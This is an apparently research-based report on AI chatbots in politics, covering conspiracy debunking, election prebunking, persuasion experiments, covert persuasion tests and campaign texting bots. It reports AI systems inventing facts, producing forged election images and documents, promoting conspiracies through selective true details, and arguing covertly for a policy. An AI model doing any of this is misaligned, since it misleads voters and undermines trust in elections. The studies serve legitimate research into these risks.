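The effect could have come from the AI's evidence, its politeness, its apparent neutrality or the length of its replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The first used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
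|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | AI instructed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
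| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, which changed few minds. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%, so conversation may add something, but most of the effect does not depend on it. The first experiment could detect only differences of roughly half the standard effect or more, so it could have missed smaller contributions from tone or framing.

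Deference to a machine does not explain the result either. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the dialogues worked whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds a little more, but the dialogues still lowered belief by 10.7 points among those with low trust.

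### Beliefs about fraud, and events that have just happened

Beliefs about election fraud might be harder to change than beliefs about the moon landing because they are tied to a party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether a chatbot could weaken them before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in 2020. One version of the chatbot tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another also appealed to their values. Both reduced confidence in the claim by about the same amount, and by more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence dropped most among people who had denied the 2020 result most strongly, although it also started highest in that group.

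*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a study in the University of Maryland's repository, had less encouraging results. Most participants' views after the study were indistinguishable from their views before it. ChatGPT also deviated from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants did not all receive the same treatment.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because average belief can fall a long way even when many people hardly change their minds. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 16.5% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the standard dialogue. In the second, 23.1% did. Of the 1,058 people in the first experiment whose explanations the team analysed, 45% had not lowered their rating at all.

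A new rumour is a different problem because an LLM's training data contains no evidence about last week's events. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, held conspiratorial views of the event. Dialogues with an LLM lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on reasons to wait until more was known.

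The later effects were mixed. When police caught a second gunman near Trump two months later, people who had completed the dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth. A month after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, but participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

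### Warning voters before they meet a rumour

A team led by the California Institute of Technology tested prebunking around the 2024 presidential election in a project known as ElectionBot (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). The team surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November, and 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November. It included voters whether or not they already believed the election rumours.

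Each voter randomly received either warnings about two related rumours or neutral material, such as how to make a plan to vote. One pair of rumours was about non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada, and the other was about dead or impossibly old people on voter rolls. About nine in ten voters discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. GPT-4o produced both the chatbot's replies and the article from the same information. All participants then read two real published articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

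ElectionBot followed a script much more closely than Costello's chatbot did. One AI agent classified the voter's message, for example as an answer, a question or a sign of frustration. A second tracked which part of the script came next. A third wrote the reply, drawing on the prebunking article and facts from the federal agency responsible for election security. This made the conversations more alike but left less room to address each voter's particular beliefs.

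After reading the rumours, voters who had been warned agreed with them 0.32 points less than voters who had not. The gap was still 0.20 points after the election. The warnings also reduced agreement with the other two rumours, which they had not mentioned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later.

The main effect is about 3 points on a 100-point scale, far less than in the debunking experiments. One likely reason is that many participants had little false belief to begin with, since Democrats' belief started at about 2.5 out of 10. Another is that others barely took part. The estimates grew when Linegar and colleagues excluded people who had sent the chatbot fewer than three messages or spent under five seconds on the article, but people who engage may also be easier to persuade.

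Among voters who received the warnings, confidence that ballots nationwide would be accurately cast and counted rose by 0.16 points out of 10. The gain was largest among Republicans, who started with the least confidence. After the election, the difference had shrunk to 0.08 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People tend to trust an election more once their side has won, and Trump's victory raised Republicans' confidence relative to other voters' by about one point, far more than any warning had. The warnings had no clear effect at any stage on voters' confidence in the count of their own ballot or of the ballots in their county.

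Gains in confidence can last longer than this. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that credible factual information produced much larger gains among Republicans, which lasted two weeks, beyond the same election.

The chatbot did not clearly beat the article. Both reduced agreement with the rumours by similar amounts. The chatbot's estimated effect on confidence in the election was larger, but the article group had only 624 people, too few to establish a small difference. Dialogue did beat a fact sheet in the experiments on the two shootings, but that fact sheet listed what was known without addressing anyone's theory, whereas the ElectionBot articles addressed the rumours that people were about to read. Together with the success of the single tailored message, this suggests that matching the evidence to the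 belief matters more than having a conversation. An election office that knows which rumours are circulating might get much of the benefit from a good web page.

### What popular chatbots do with election falsehoods

In all these experiments, researchers had instructed the AI to correct people. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools without such instructions between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), a member of the team, describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

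In the first half of the study, the team presented six chatbots with common false claims, based on the profiles and posts of election deniers, about voting machines, mass fraud and similar subjects. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. The chatbots made some smaller mistakes. Claude, for instance, correctly rejected one fraud claim but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

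Results were much worse in the second half of the study. Every tool the researchers asked for deceptive election media produced some that was convincing, including staged scenes of ballot fraud and forged government documents. Some tools left out an incriminating detail instead of refusing, but the detail was easy to add back. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

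A model can reject a false claim about voting machines because its training data contains many accounts of how the machines work, but it has nothing comparable for a picture made a minute ago. Hidden digital labels could help identify such images, and California now requires AI companies to include them in generated images. However, Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for them.

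Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October and also found little improvement, as they report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. Only one company had made real progress on safety. ChatGPT now answered requests for fake election images with obvious cartoons, as Ahmed reports, but Gemini had dropped its visible watermark and Meta AI produced a forged document that it had refused to make in April.

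Chatbots can also fail on text when the falsehood is new. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods to users. The Brennan Center had tested well-known claims that had been rebutted for years, so its reassuring result does not apply to new falsehoods.

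### Who would have such a conversation

Survey volunteers may be easier to persuade than committed believers. Participants in *Just the Facts* were more educated and less religious than Americans in general. However, they signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. In the second experiment, the dialogue lowered belief relative to the control group by 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, and by 14.7 points among the others. The reduction was 7.3 points among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief. Commitment and social support may therefore weaken the effect, but neither removes it. People who would never join a university's survey could still respond differently.

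A bigger obstacle is that people rarely look for someone to prove them wrong. Few of the political messages in Zu's collection expressed an opinion, and presumably fewer invited correction. Paying people to discuss their beliefs with an AI for ten minutes skips what would be the hardest step in real life, getting them to start the conversation. The single-message result offers a partial solution, because a short tailored reply could appear wherever people already ask questions or post claims. Someone would still have to post it, and readers could scroll past it.

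### The same skill in the service of falsehood

If evidence changes minds, invented evidence might too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed an LLM to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with safeguards, had almost the same effects. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

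An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the promotional effect to 4.6 points and left the debunking effect nearly intact, at 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was told to promote. In the others, it could still mislead by selecting true details that hinted at a false conclusion, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss. Among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theories as instructed. GPT-5.2 usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points, which indicates that companies can build models that resist this use.

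A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. Everyone misled in the experiment got this correction immediately, but a propagandist has no reason to provide one.

Debunking had a clearer advantage over promotion in what people were willing to share. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations that promoted the theory increased willingness to post in its favour by less than 9 points with each of the four models. These were mock posts, but if people behave the same way on real platforms, a correction could reach some who would never ask a chatbot for one.

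## Chatbots that argue for a candidate or policy

Fact-checkers can't settle most political disagreements. Two people may accept the same statistics about the minimum wage and still disagree about whether to raise it. Researchers have tested LLMs on such questions too, usually by paying people to talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In these tests, the latest chatbots persuade people better than campaign ads or expert debaters. But few voters would have such a conversation unpaid, so the effect on an election can be small even when the experimental effect is large.

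### Why a conversation can persuade more than an advertisement

Suppose a voter opposes a higher minimum wage because she thinks it would close the shops in her town. An advertisement about struggling families does not address that objection. A chatbot can ask what worries her, offer evidence about shop closures and respond to her doubts. It can also keep supplying facts as long as she keeps replying, while a 30-second ad has time for only a few.

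In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults who talked with GPT-4.5 moved 3.6 points further on a 0 to 100 attitude scale than those who read a 200-word message by the same model, making conversation 52% more persuasive. With GPT-4o, the advantage was 41%. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly improved on one generic message. In the debunking experiments, a single message also had most of the effect of a full dialogue. Conversation probably helps, but much of the persuasion seems to come from the arguments themselves.

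A chatbot is useful to a campaign only if it persuades people better than the ads the campaign already has. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested two versions of Claude against persuasive videos, including real campaign ads, and found no consistent advantage for the chatbots. By August 2025, newer models were more persuasive than video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, a short video in favour of the policy raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Better models may not be the only reason for the change, because the newer chatbots also wrote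 more, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 281 in the last of the earlier experiments.

### Harris, Trump and elections abroad

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

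Similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had double-digit effects. Americans had probably heard so much about Trump and Harris that six more minutes of conversation could add little, while fewer probably had a settled view on psychedelics.

A firm Trump supporter who moves 3.9 points towards Harris is still a Trump supporter, so these points can't be counted as votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That may have put some of them on guard, but people who agree to such a conversation may be unusually willing to listen.

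### What makes a chatbot more persuasive, and less accurate

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the largest on the subject. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, 19 LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team measured each effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose the most promising one. This raised the effect of a small open model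 from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Some small open models can run on a laptop, so large companies aren't the only ones able to use this method.

Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points, which fits poorly with the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal details. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than the plain instruction did. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

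Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. The researchers' automated fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

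The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from the falsehoods. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up. If so, developers could reduce the inaccuracy without losing much persuasive power, but a campaign that cares only about results would have little reason to request this.

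The trade-off may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of fact-heavy instruction with newer models and found no overall gain. The instruction helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations were no more persuasive when the chatbot cited more sources and numbers, but they were more persuasive when it suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. The second pattern is only a correlation, and the chatbot may well suggest an action because the user has already begun to agree.

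### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants discussed a British policy in a text chat without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

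| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

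The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly without these limits. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the length, speed and content of its messages changed together, the comparison can't show that the number of claims alone explains the lead. Still, the number of claims also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive.

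The canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm, were typing to strangers. People may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them. The AI also raised more money than they did in the same text format. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

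Getting people to act seems to require different methods from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the version instructed to supply facts about the issue produced the fewest. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among people who had not. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its own side even if it converted nobody, and studies that measure only opinions would miss this effect.

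### How long the effects last

About a third of the effect remained after a month in Lin's study, and about 40% in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the contest with debaters contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

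A conversation in January would therefore do little for a candidate in November. One in the last week of October might do much more, but by then every campaign is competing for voters' attention.

### Covert argument in everyday use

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately. A company that wanted to influence opinion could do so much more subtly, over months of people's daily conversations with its chatbot.

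Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test stealth persuasion. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

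The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21. The 1-point effect could be zero, since its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7, but the covert arguments' effect across all three questions was just large enough to detect.

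One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. Only a third of the covert group had seen a mention in the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% of the group still never encountered one. Rarity does not explain everything, though. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 from the openly persuasive chatbot.

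The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas some of the covert mentions were weeks old. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the subject within a day of the final survey. The covert effect was about three times larger in this group, but still less than a third of the open one. Fading over time therefore explains at most part of the difference.

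Another test with the same participants shows how much attention matters. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion almost half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and a clear effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics were different, but persuasion worked much better once people were discussing the subject.

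Users rated even the restrained covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it as much as the others during the study.

### Getting voters to start the conversation

Chen and colleagues also tried to recruit people for political conversations outside a survey, using ads on Meta's platforms. One ad offered $1 for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The team estimated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

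By one estimate, each persuaded voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with video ads. This assumes that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the experiment, while an ad would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. With the median, the same calculation gives about $7 per voter for ads. The newer chatbots' lead over ads is too small to make up that difference.

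Who starts the conversation will partly determine whether the gap between experiments and ordinary life lasts. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about one in 200 American conversations with Claude. Only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. When a voter asks about a candidate, the chatbot has the voter's full attention and the opening that the covert version had to wait for.

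People who bring up politics with a chatbot may be hard to persuade, though. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged, and such people tend to have firm views. This fits the poll in which undecided voters were less likely than committed partisans to plan on asking a chatbot about candidates. Campaigns can also start conversations themselves, for instance by text message, but voters can ignore or resent them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most persuasion studies give participants no choice about seeing the messages and don't ask whether they consider such outreach legitimate.

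The gap will therefore probably narrow for people who come to rely on chatbots for advice, and more slowly, if at all, for those who avoid politics. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated open conversations have a cumulative effect over months or whether people stop listening. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, co-author of *Don't Panic (Yet)*, worries less about swayed elections than about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

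### Better argument, or just more of it

Persuasion is not harmful in itself. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes a democratic ideal in which people weigh the evidence for different views and yield to what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". This ideal requires reliable information about many positions.

Several findings suggest that chatbots could bring politics closer to this ideal. In the largest experiments, facts changed opinions more than moral appeals did, and deliberate fabrication did not increase persuasion. In Lin's study, chatbots were more persuasive about policies than about personalities. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they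 thought an AI had written the argument. Bailey and Torres add that cheap chatbots could give campaigns with little money a kind of personal contact that once required a large staff.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the ideal. When the AI beat debaters, it made 37 checkable claims in about 14 minutes, more than anyone could check in that time, and it lost its lead when it had to write at the debaters' pace. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. According to Vargiu and Nai, chatbots in Lin's study made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

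*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but did not raise it when the AI argued for what they already believed. Lower confidence is good if people had been ignoring sound objections, but bad if their doubts rest on invented statistics.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers a possible arms race in which each side finds or invents facts for its models to use, and thinks facts would keep some of their value even then. The experiments can't settle this, because participants usually heard one chatbot argue one side. A voter who heard equally capable chatbots argue for both candidates might end up better informed, or might give up on working out which claims were true.

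Equal access would not remove the power of the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides in a contest depend on the same few models, their makers can favour one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The weak effect of covert argument is somewhat reassuring, but that experiment covered a single issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions, without retraining the model. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect a company's interference by repeatedly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers become more politicised. This would reveal a sudden change more easily than a slant present since the model's release.

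## How campaigns use AI to write, translate and reach voters

In nearly all of those experiments, researchers ran the chatbots. Campaigns use AI mainly for work voters never see, such as summarising news coverage and writing first drafts, and the press gives this work little coverage. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections. About 64% dealt with deceptive uses, and only 9% discussed how AI might improve a campaign's operations or its contact with voters.

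### What campaign professionals report

*Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), found that 57% used AI at work every day in March 2026, up from 34% a year earlier. Daily use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%). Asked how AI had helped most, 38% mentioned drafting proposals and other internal documents, and 37% mentioned summarising research, news or transcripts. Fewer than one in five mentioned producing videos, graphics or other creative content.

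Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, got similar answers when it surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026. Research (65%), news monitoring (64%) and drafting (59%) were among the most common uses, while 22% used AI to target voters and 18% to run chatbots or automated replies.

Both surveys may overstate how common AI use is, since people who use it are more likely to answer questions about it. Neither measured the time or money it saved. Among the consultants, 35% called AI very effective in improving their work, but most of their firms pay for AI tools, which may have biased their answers.

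### Research and drafting

A campaign has to study its opponent, its own candidate and the district. An LLM can summarise years of an opponent's speeches in minutes, work that might take a junior researcher days. The summary may leave out context or include a quotation the opponent never said, so someone still has to check it against the originals. About two-thirds of the consultants had run into problems with the accuracy or reliability of AI's output, the most common difficulty they mentioned.

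AI can also write the first draft of a speech, a fundraising email or a week of social media posts, which helps most when a campaign has nobody else to do it. If nobody checks the draft, its mistakes reach voters. Fortune (2024) reported that the re-election campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff promoted fake news stories that ChatGPT had generated. Dull writing is probably a more common problem than false writing. The consultant Ben Haynes says in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that voters tend to notice when AI has written a campaign's website, mail or speeches.

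In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) applied AI-detection software to nearly 30,000 passages from the websites, X posts and emails of American candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. The software flagged 7.6% as at least partly written by AI. Another model flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

These shares look low next to surveys in which most professionals report drafting with AI. However, much of that drafting is internal, the surveys are more recent, and detectors can miss text that a person has edited. The image figure is also uncertain, because false positives could account for the whole 6.1%. In a check on 340 labelled images, half of them AI-made, the model missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others.

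### Translation, cloned voices and advertisements

Campaigns used to need a translator or a bilingual volunteer to address voters in another language. AI can now translate a leaflet in seconds and a speech live. In December 2023, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke in Hindi in Varanasi while government software translated him into Tamil for part of the audience. But the campaigns that most need a translation are the least able to check it. If nobody on the staff reads Vietnamese, a mistranslated pledge can reach thousands of voters before one of them complains.

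Voice cloning lets politicians give speeches they can't deliver themselves. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison before the February 2024 election. At an online rally, his party played a speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers, in a clone of his voice. Candidates backed by the party won more seats than any other group, but Khan was already very popular, and there is no good way to tell how much the clone helped. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman who had lost most of her speech to a neurological disease, addressed the House of Representatives in an AI version of her former voice. She was not seeking re-election, so her case is better evidence of what a candidate with a disability could do than of how voters would respond.

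Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate for Congress in Virginia, built a chatbot to stand in for his opponent, the incumbent Don Beyer, in a 2024 debate. Communications of the ACM's *Virginia Congressional Candidate Creates AI Chatbot as Debate Stand-In for Incumbent* reports that Hensel trained it on Beyer's websites and press releases, among other sources. Beyer had declined to take part, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). The chatbot may have summarized his positions fairly, but he had no say in its answers, whereas Khan and Wexton had chosen to use their clones.

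Consultants are more accepting of cloned voices than voters are. In the AAPC survey, 48% considered it ethical to generate audio of a candidate reading their own printed words if the ad disclosed this, and 40% considered it unethical. Without disclosure, 76% considered it unethical. In the survey of likely voters described earlier, most objected even with a label.

AI can replace the actors, film crew and much of the editing in a campaign advertisement. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, who was challenging John Cornyn for the Republican Senate nomination in Texas, released an AI-generated ad that showed Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. One consultant in the AAPC survey saw no ethical difference between AI dramatisations and hiring actors. The comparison is reasonable for an obvious spoof like Paxton's, but weaker for a scene that viewers take for real footage.

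### Texts and calls that answer back

The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, used AI chatbots to text voters, although Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS that he saw the chatbots as another way to make people feel listened to, and that using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that campaigns load an LLM with approved material and tell it how to engage voters. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), and the AI takes over when someone replies. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells one such system, says it answers within 30 seconds in any language. The system does the work of volunteers who would otherwise type each reply, and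 it can hold thousands of conversations a day while recording what voters care about.

No campaign could approve that many replies in advance, so campaigns supervise a chatbot mostly by choosing its material and instructions beforehand, which may not be enough. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win handles outreach for progressives, told NPR that a chatbot might give false information, and that people can get it to say "pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

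An early AI phone caller had a similar weakness. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used one named Ashley that spoke more than 20 languages. Swenson's *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* describes a test in which Ashley answered questions about Daniels accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. Daniels's spokesperson said in a report carried by iNFOnews that some voters talked to Ashley at length, while many gave one-word answers.

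Whether voters learn that they are texting with software depends on where they live and who is texting them. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the use of a virtual assistant in the first message. Some vendors train their bots to sound like the candidate, and they told NPR that their clients prefer not to discuss this publicly. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks campaigns should tell people immediately. He adds that even with a disclaimer, using a bot would defeat the original purpose of campaign texting, which was to put voters in touch with other people.

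The clearest figures on how voters respond come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. One message described its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Just over 10,000 people, about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If one in ten of them had changed their vote as a result, about 1,000 votes would have changed in a race Taylor won easily.

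Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to its texts, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1%. The 5–10% and 1% rates could both be true if many people received several texts or replied only to say no. All these figures come from organisations with an interest in the technology, and they measure replies rather than votes.

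### Learning from the replies

Volunteers have always reported what they heard at the door, but few campaigns had the staff to read thousands of notes. Convos gives its clients a summary of voters' most common questions and frustrations. Anchor Change describes a more elaborate system under development for progressive campaigns. After a visit, a canvasser records a voice memo, and an AI agent transcribes it, tags the issues the voter raised and drafts a follow-up text that is ready to send.

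This saves a lot of reading and typing, but the summary can mislead even when the software classifies every message correctly, because people who text back a political bot may not be typical voters. If 1% of voters reply, the campaign learns only what that 1% is worried about. Using AI can also put voters' privacy at risk. Consumer chatbots often use what people type for further training, so a careless staff member could hand over names and addresses from the voter file. About 23% of the professionals in Anchor Change's survey used AI to analyse voter data, and 33% worked without any AI policy.

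### Takahiro Anno and Team Mirai

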